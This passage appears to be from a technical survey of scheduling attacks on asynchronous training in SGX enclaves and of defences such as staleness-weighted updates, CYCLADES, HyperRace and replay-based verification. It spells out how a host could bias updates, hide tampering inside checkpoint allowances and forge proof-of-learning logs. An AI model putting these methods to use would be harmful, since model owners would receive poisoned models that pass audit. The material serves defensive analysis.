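Here η is the server's learning rate and p is the delay, which is one more than the staleness. A worker that started from the latest model has p = 1.

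The method is designed to handle slow machines and gradients that are occasionally very large, as is common in the transformer networks behind language models. Sun and colleagues prove that it converges even when delays have no upper bound, provided that a fixed share of the updates arrive promptly and there aren't too many workers. As in the earlier theory, the guarantee covers the best model reached during training, not the final one.

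Sun and colleagues tested the rule with simulated slow workers and no attacker. When workers were very slow and fetched the newest model as soon as they had sent their changes, the rule raised the average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, from 83.34 to 84.35. When they instead waited for the server to send the model, the score fell from 82.00 to 81.65. On CIFAR-10, the rule made one of two training methods converge at many settings where it had previously failed. They didn't test the rule on a large system of real, unequal machines.

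The rule seems to work well against the many-thread attack at first. N updates from the same model have a total weight of

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

which is only about 7.5 for 1,000 threads. But ordinary updates lose weight too. With 100 equally fast workers, a normal update has a delay of 100 and gets a weight of 1/100. The developer will probably raise η to make up for this, perhaps by a factor of 100, and an update with a delay of 1 then counts as much as 100 ordinary ones.

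A host can easily produce such an update by pausing every worker except one with a lopsided minibatch, and letting that worker read the model and write immediately. The step is 100 times the normal size, as in the attack with an old learning rate, but here the learning rate is current. A burst of 100 updates computed from the same model would count as much as about 519 ordinary ones, or about five times as much as without the rule. These figures follow from the formula, and nobody has tried the attack.

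Sun and colleagues also analyse a version that divides by the delay or the number of workers, whichever is larger. They introduced it to remove the condition on prompt updates, and it also removes the advantage of being unusually fast. However, a burst from all the workers is still applied at full strength, because none of its updates has a delay greater than the number of workers.

Their algorithm does protect against an old learning rate. A worker uses the local rate for the round in which it fetched the model, so an old rate always comes with an old model. If A had fetched its model in epoch 100, its delay by the end would be about 1.76 million updates, and its weight would be practically zero.

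The paper's other method corrects late updates instead of shrinking them, by estimating how the gradient has changed since the worker fetched the model. On the parabola with steepness h, the old gradient is h · x_old, and adding h · (x_now − x_old) gives exactly the current gradient. A burst of stale updates would then act like ordinary steps taken in sequence. In a real network, the server must estimate the steepness from squared gradients, and the correction can't remove the bias of an unbalanced minibatch. The correction changed the GLUE average only slightly and inconsistently.

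### Updates that cannot collide

The rules so far restrict the schedule, but a program can also make the schedule irrelevant. *CYCLADES* (Pan, Lam and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to run SGD on many cores with the same result as on one, using the sparsity that Hogwild! relies on.

Suppose the program predicts film ratings, and a batch contains four of them: Ann's rating of film 1, Ben's of film 2, Ann's of film 3 and Cem's of film 2. Ann's ratings both change the parameters that describe her, and Ben's and Cem's both change the parameters that describe film 2. CYCLADES therefore puts Ann's ratings in one group and Ben's and Cem's in another, and gives each group to one core, which processes the ratings in their original order. The groups share no parameters, so the result is the same whichever core finishes first. All cores finish the batch before any of them starts the next.

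A host that pauses threads can slow this program down but can't change its result. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues accept that this defence would defeat their attacks, although neither paper tests it.

The method needs many small groups. If there are n possible updates and each conflicts with at most Δ others, Pan and colleagues draw batches of

B = (1 − ε) · n / Δ

updates, where ε is a number between 0 and 1. They prove that the largest group then very probably contains no more than a constant times log n / ε² updates. In an experiment with about ten million film ratings, batches of 5,000 split into an average of 1,664 groups of about three.

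On such problems, protection from the scheduler may not slow training. With 18 threads, CYCLADES was 9 to 10 times as fast as a serial program at predicting ratings and learning word representations, compared with 7 to 9 times for Hogwild!. When the learning rate fell by 5% after each epoch, predicting ratings was 6 to 7 times as fast as the serial program with CYCLADES and at most 5 times as fast with Hogwild!. Forming the groups took as much time as 4 to 14 epochs of Hogwild!, but the program needs to do this only once per dataset.

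In a typical image network, nearly every update changes nearly every parameter, so each update conflicts with all the others. Δ is then n − 1, and the formula gives batches of about one update. CYCLADES would still produce the right model, but with only one core working at a time. Even a few shared parameters can limit the speedup. In Pan and colleagues' test on classifying malicious web addresses, most conflicts came from a small number of very common features, and removing no more than 0.05% of the 3.2 million features allowed much better speedups. An image network can't drop its shared parameters, so the practical alternative is synchronous training, in which workers wait for each other at every step.

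### Hiding the minibatch from the host

The label-biasing and many-thread attacks work only if the host can see which images a worker has drawn. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues mention T-SGX, a 2017 defence against observation through page faults, but warn that a host has many other precise ways to observe an enclave.

The program could instead rearrange the images themselves with an oblivious sort, which accesses memory in the same pattern whatever the data. The sort needs about n · (log₂ n)² swaps for n images, or roughly 12 million for CIFAR-10 and 400 million for a million images. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues expect a huge overhead but didn't measure it. The indiscriminate attack would still work against this defence.

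### Detecting interruptions

*Defeating Speculative-Execution Attacks on SGX with HYPERRACE*, by Chen, Li and colleagues, describes a defence that controls which threads share a core with an enclave. Many Intel cores can run two threads at once, and an attacker on the same core can learn about an enclave from the hardware they share. HyperRace occupies the second slot with its own thread. The operating system is untrusted and may put that thread on a different core, so HyperRace checks the placement with a deliberate data race. Both threads repeatedly write different values to one variable and read it back. They almost always read each other's values if they share a core, because they also share its fast cache, but hardly ever do otherwise. The extra thread does no training, so only half of the core's hardware threads do useful work.

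HyperRace also detects interruptions. The program places a marker in a fixed area of enclave memory, and when an enclave thread is interrupted, the processor saves the thread's state there and overwrites the marker. HyperRace has to tolerate some interruptions because an operating system causes them in normal operation, but one pause in 350 epochs of training is enough for an attack.

To protect secrets in memory, Chen and colleagues propose a stricter rule. The operating system switches off interrupts for a short time, such as one second, and the enclave signs its result only if the marker is intact. Chen and colleagues didn't consider training, but a training program could treat each step the same way, from drawing the minibatch to writing the update, and repeat interrupted steps with the same minibatch. The host could no longer hold back a worker whose minibatch it had seen. It could still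 pause workers between steps, so the program would also need to keep their learning rates current.

A worker that checks the marker before writing could still be interrupted between the check and the write. *AEX-Notify* (Constable, Van Bulck et al., 2023) describes an SGX extension of the same name that runs trusted code inside the enclave whenever the enclave resumes after an interruption. In a training program, this code could check the epoch and make the worker discard an outdated update, though nobody appears to have built this.

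Constable and colleagues use AEX-Notify for a different purpose, to stop a host from interrupting an enclave after every instruction, which is called single-stepping. These attacks slow down the next instruction so that a timer interrupt can hit it. The trusted code loads what the instruction needs in advance, so it finishes too quickly for the timer to hit. In tests that favoured the attacker, this prevented reliable single-stepping. Linux has since added support for the extension, according to Phoronix's *Intel SGX Async Exit Notification "AEX Notify" Lands In Linux 6.2*.

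This protection does little for asynchronous training. The host needs to pause a worker only once, for a long time, and the trusted code can't run until the host resumes that worker. Constable and colleagues treat attacks that observe memory pages as out of scope, and they assume that threads properly synchronise their access to shared data, which threads in Hogwild! don't do by design. *AEX-NStep* (2025) reports attacks that extract cryptographic keys from enclaves despite AEX-Notify, and concludes that the extension is unsuitable for machines that run two threads per core.

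A host may still control the schedule when training runs on a GPU, because a program on the CPU normally starts each piece of GPU work. If the host delays this program, it also delays the worker's updates. A GPU's confidential-computing mode can encrypt data and prove which software the GPU runs, but neither ability determines when a worker runs. Asynchronous training on such GPUs would therefore still need rules that keep learning rates current and limit bursts of updates from the same model.

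## Deterministic training and replay as a check on the trainer

A customer who can't restrict the host during training can check the host's work afterwards by having someone else repeat the run. If training is deterministic, two honest runs produce bit-for-bit identical parameters, so any difference shows that one of the two parties didn't follow the agreed procedure. The check would also catch altered data or a planted backdoor, and it doesn't require an enclave.

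The check fails when two honest runs also differ. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) measured this difference in *Proof-of-Learning* for ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10. They repeated a run from the same starting parameters with the same minibatches, and compared the error with the distance between two models trained independently, from different starting parameters and with different minibatches. When they repeated one step at a time, the largest error was 0.001 of that distance. When they repeated all 200 epochs in one go, it was 0.955, so the two runs ended almost as far apart as unrelated models. PyTorch's deterministic operations reduced this to 0.569, but they made training much slower and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. For the larger ResNet-50, they didn't reduce the error.

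### An allowance at every checkpoint

A checker can avoid this build-up by working in short stretches. The trainer saves the model at regular intervals (checkpoints). The checker starts from each checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one and accepts a small difference. The definition in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) amounts to requiring, for every checkpoint θ_i,

distance(θ_{i+1}, g(θ_i, x_i)) ≤ d

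where g repeats the training on the recorded data x_i, and d is the allowance.

A dishonest trainer can hide changes inside this allowance. He trains honestly up to the first checkpoint, adds a change of length d to the parameters, saves the result and carries on from there. The checker finds a difference of d and accepts it. It then starts the next stretch from the altered checkpoint, so the first change never counts again. If the trainer adds a change in the same direction at each of K checkpoints, the total is

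K · d

or slightly less, because he has to leave room for genuine noise.

Whether the final model moves that far depends on whether training shrinks, preserves or amplifies the displacement. If each stretch of training halves the displacement, it never exceeds 2d. In directions where the loss hardly changes, training doesn't correct the displacement, so the model moves the full distance. Training can also amplify a change, as it did when Summers and Dinneen altered a single weight.

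Even an allowance that looks strict can add up over many checkpoints. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) used an allowance of 0.008 of the distance between independently trained models. At that setting, 125 checkpoints would let a trainer inject changes as large as that whole distance.

### Forging a training history

Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which a verifier repeats stretches of a training run. They wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model, and to check workers to whom a model's owner had delegated training. The trainer logs the parameters every k steps, the examples in each minibatch, signatures of the data, and settings such as the learning rate. To save computation, the verifier repeats only the few stretches in each epoch where the parameters changed most between checkpoints. They reasoned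 that these changes tend to be small in honest training and that a forged log needs large ones. They tried several ways to forge a log and found none that took less computation than training.

Fang and colleagues, a group that included several of the same researchers, then found two. In the first, an attacker has a stolen model and wants a log that seems to show how he trained it:

1. He makes up a starting model and places checkpoints on a straight line from it to the stolen one, closer together than the allowance.
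2. He writes a learning rate close to zero into the log.
3. The verifier repeats a stretch with that learning rate, and its model hardly moves. It therefore ends up within the allowance of the next checkpoint.

The forged log passed even when the verifier checked every update, and each forged update took less computation than running the model once. The forgery depends on the verifier taking the learning rate from the log. A customer who had prescribed the learning rate would notice the forgery, but would still miss small changes that a trainer adds to genuine training.

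The second attack exploits the fact that the verifier checks only the largest updates. If the verifier checks five per epoch, the attacker makes five genuine updates with a large learning rate and invents the rest, so the verifier always picks the genuine ones.

Neither attack tries to damage a customer's model, but Fang and colleagues point out that a loose allowance can also let a log lead to new final parameters, which a dishonest trainer would want. As a partial remedy, they suggest an allowance that depends on the size of each change, so that the verifier accepts a difference only if it is smaller than both the logged change and the repeated one. This stopped all the attacks known at the time, but two changes of equal length can pass while pointing almost 60 degrees apart. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently derive the best allowance, because there is no precise model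 of how noise affects training.

### Recording the rounding choices

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) made it possible to compare results exactly between different types of GPU, with no allowance for numerical differences. With fixed seeds and deterministic settings, repeated runs on one type already gave identical results. Results still differed between types because each type divides the same calculation differently among its processors and so adds numbers in a different order.

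In one method, the trainer and the auditor both compute each layer in 64-bit precision and round the result to 32 bits. The differences between GPUs start in the last digits, so rounding usually removes them. It fails when a value lies almost halfway between two representable numbers. For example, if both round to whole numbers and the trainer's GPU computes 2.4999 while the auditor's computes 2.5001, the trainer gets 2 and the auditor gets 3. The trainer therefore records that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too.

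An auditor that copied every recorded rounding direction would introduce new errors. If the trainer computes 3.0001, it rounds down to 3. An auditor that computes 2.9999 would also get 3 by ordinary rounding, but would get 2 if it copied the trainer and rounded down. The trainer therefore records a direction only when the value is farther than a threshold from the rounded result, and otherwise records "ignore". The threshold for each operation depends on how much its results differ between GPUs. It is lower for convolutions, which involve long sums, than for normalisation.

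The trainer also computes a hash of the parameters at regular intervals and combines these hashes in pairs until a single one remains. If the auditor ends up with the same final hash, both have the same model at every checkpoint. If the final hashes differ, the trainer and auditor work back down through the pairs to find the first checkpoint where their hashes differ. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons. A judge with little computing power then has to repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it.

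Srivastava and colleagues tested the method by training a ResNet-50 (23 million parameters) on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and fine-tuning GPT-2 (117 million parameters) on Shakespeare for one epoch. The auditor reproduced the trainer's parameters exactly for every pairing of three NVIDIA GPUs (the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti), but rounding without the recorded directions was not enough for an exact match.

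They also had to draw the random numbers for dropout in smaller pieces. With the same seed, PyTorch gave identical numbers across five GPU types only if the program requested no more than 40,960 at once.

After compression, the record of rounding directions took 96 megabytes per training step for ResNet-50 and 20 megabytes for GPT-2. A complete record would take about 7.5 terabytes for ResNet-50, which trained for about 78,200 steps, and about 43 gigabytes for GPT-2, which trained for about 2,150. Srivastava and colleagues calculate that proof-of-learning would need 2.78 gigabytes per step for GPT-2 if it saved the model at every step, about 140 times as much as the rounding record. For ResNet-50, the rounding record saves little or no space, because the model's 23 million 32-bit parameters take only about 92 megabytes.

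The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per step, so nearly all of the record went unused, but the trainer can't tell in advance which values will need correcting. When Srivastava and colleagues rounded more coarsely, to 27 bits or fewer, the auditor needed no corrections in these tests. The models performed about as well, although training took longer.

### What a dishonest trainer can still choose

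Recorded rounding leaves some decisions to the trainer. If he knows which GPU the auditor uses, he can find n values close to a rounding boundary, choose which way to round each one, and so select among up to 2^n models that would all pass the audit. At 25 corrections per step, n would be about two million for the ResNet-50 run.

Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to plant a particular backdoor, because every one of these models comes from the correct data and settings. They also found that training on different GPUs moved the parameters by an average distance of 1.1, compared with 133.2 for training with a different data order. They reason that a customer who would accept any random data order would probably accept any of these models too.

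This is reassuring about accidental differences, but a dishonest trainer would choose the rounding directions deliberately, so the measured distance is weak evidence of what he could achieve. The comparison with data order is also awkward, because Shumailov and colleagues ruined models by choosing the order. A customer who accepts a random order therefore has no reason to accept one that the trainer picked.

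The paper's correction rule also seems to allow more than its security analysis assumes. According to the analysis, the auditor copies a direction only when both GPUs' values are close to the boundary, but the written procedure doesn't make the auditor check how close its own value is. A lying trainer could therefore record false directions for many more values and shift each to the neighbouring number. The auditor could refuse to correct values far from a boundary, or become suspicious when it has to make thousands of corrections per step instead of 25.

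### Fixing the order of every addition

If the software fixes the order of all additions, there are no rounding choices to record. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) does this with a library called RepOps. Each number in the product of two matrices is a separate sum. RepOps computes many of these sums in parallel but always adds the terms within a sum in the same order. GPUs that follow the standard for 32-bit arithmetic then produce the same bits.

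Verde is a procedure for settling disputes that is built on this library. A customer gives the same job to at least two providers and receives the correct model as long as one of them is honest. If their results differ, the providers send a referee the hashes of their checkpoints. They then repeat the first stretch of training on which they disagree, with more closely spaced checkpoints, until they have narrowed the dispute to one training step. With 20 checkpoints per round, they repeat less than 6% of the training. They then compare hashes for each operation within that step. The referee recomputes only the first disputed operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

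These are the measured costs of recorded rounding and RepOps in training:

| Method | Training job | Extra time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded rounding | ResNet-50 | 17% for the trainer, 29% for the auditor |
| Recorded rounding | GPT-2, fine-tuning | 38% for the trainer, 69% for the auditor |
| RepOps | DistilBERT (66 million parameters), T4 GPU | 258% |
| RepOps | DistilBERT, A100 GPU | 312% |
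| RepOps | Llama with 1 billion parameters, T4 GPU | 374% |
| RepOps | Llama with 1 billion parameters, A100 GPU | 67% |
| RepOps | Llama with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning, A100 GPU | 126% |

The two methods are hard to compare. Srivastava and colleagues don't give the precision of their baseline. If it already used 64 bits, their method slows ordinary 32-bit training by more than the table suggests. Arun and colleagues compare RepOps with PyTorch in 32-bit precision, but many developers train in faster 16-bit formats. Arun and colleagues also criticise the 18 megabytes per step that Srivastava and colleagues' method needs for GPT-2 at its coarsest rounding, and say the model had 1.5 billion parameters. It had only 117 million, so storage may be a bigger problem for large models than their comparison implies.

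Verde's customer also pays for at least two runs. For the smaller Llama model on an A100, two runs take about 3.3 times the computation of one ordinary run. Arun and colleagues estimate that the alternative, a cryptographic proof of correct training, takes at least 10,000 times the computation.

A fixed order alone doesn't make all GPUs produce the same results. Their tensor cores, which do most of the fast matrix arithmetic, add numbers internally in undocumented ways that differ between generations. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* describes matrix routines that avoid tensor cores and give bit-identical results on three generations, though only for running trained models. This also required switching off the automatic search for the fastest version of each routine. Across three types of GPU, the search chose the same version for only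 three of nine matrix shapes, and for one shape its choice changed when the search was repeated on a single GPU.

### Determinism in a large training system

Developers of large models have their own reasons to want identical runs. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes deterministic routines for every stage from pretraining to deployment. These routines help engineers find faulty hardware and trace sudden jumps in the loss, and they keep results consistent between training and deployment. The report doesn't present them as a way for outsiders to check the training.

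Most of the variation came from the backward pass, and the developers removed it in three places:

- In attention, many processors on a GPU added their contributions to the same totals as they finished. Each now has its own storage area, and the program adds up these areas in a fixed order.
- The model sends each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks, called experts, which may be on other GPUs. Several GPUs used to compete for positions in the same storage area. The program now determines the order beforehand and gives each sender a separate area.
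- For one small matrix multiplication, the program has to split the sums among processors. It stores the partial sums and adds them in a fixed order afterwards.

The report calls the overhead minimal, but its description of these routines does not give a measurement of the total overhead. It also claims that the new matrix multiplication is at least as fast as the usual method in most major cases.

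*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of the slowdown from fixing the order of operations. It cites earlier reports of up to 20%. With its own compiler changes, 19 of 27 GPU routines ran within 10% of the speed of versions with a free order, and five were faster.

PyTorch guarantees deterministic results only within one release on one platform, and a new graphics driver can change the results of an unchanged program. An auditor therefore has to reproduce the trainer's software as well as the data and settings. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V4, the auditor would also need about as many GPUs as the trainer used, or would have to check only parts of the run.

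### A faithful replay of a harmful schedule

In synchronous training, fixing the order of additions keeps the scheduler from affecting the result. The host can then only slow the run down, and a replay confirms that it did nothing else. Asynchronous training has many correct outcomes, so an auditor needs a record of a run's schedule to repeat it exactly. For each update, the record would have to contain the minibatch, the learning rate, the version of the model that the worker read and the point at which the update took effect.

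Such a record would not prevent Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues' attack. Suppose a host pauses a worker in epoch 100 and releases it at the end of training. The host records that this worker read the finished model, used a minibatch with 19 cats among 64 images and applied a learning rate of 0.1. The auditor repeats these steps and gets the same damaged model, bit for bit. Because every calculation was correct, the auditor can confirm only that the host followed the schedule it recorded.

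The auditor can still examine the schedule. An ordinary minibatch of 64 contains at least 19 cats about once in 100,000 draws, so such a minibatch in the last update would be suspicious, as would a learning rate that should have fallen 250 epochs earlier. But the program allowed both, and the host could blame a slow machine. The auditor can reject the model only if the customer set a rule beforehand, such as a check on the learning rate.

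A schedule fixed before training removes the host's choice. For example, ten workers could take turns, with each gradient always computed on the model as it was nine updates earlier. If a worker is late, the others wait. They still compute in parallel, but only as fast as the slowest one, which gives up much of the advantage of asynchronous training. The pipeline that Zmushko and colleagues used already works this way, with a constant delay of one step.

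The data order also has to be fixed in advance, and the customer must choose both the seed that determines it and the schedule, so that the host can't commit to a harmful combination. A deterministic program can then produce only one result, and a replay can confirm that the host delivered it.

### Replay for asynchronous training

None of these schemes replays an asynchronous run. Proof-of-learning comes closest, because Jia and colleagues also intended it for training with many untrusted workers, who would each prove their own steps to the model's owner. Such a proof could show that an asynchronous worker computed its gradient correctly from the model it received, but not that the update arrived at a reasonable time. Recorded rounding and Verde treat training as a single sequence of steps. Srivastava and colleagues leave distributed training to future work, and RepOps currently covers only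 one GPU per provider. *DeepSeek-V4* covers many GPUs, but the variation it removes comes from the order of additions within a step.

With a parameter server, a few numbers per update would be enough to record the schedule, because every worker receives a complete version of the model. Hogwild! is much harder to replay because a worker may read a mixture of old and new parameters. The record would have to show, for each parameter, which updates had already arrived. Even at one byte per parameter, the record would take about 11 megabytes per step for ResNet-18, or 3 terabytes for one worker over 350 epochs. Writing it would also slow the threads and change their timing. A lock around the whole model would make the record short again, but training would lose the speed that Hogwild! provides.
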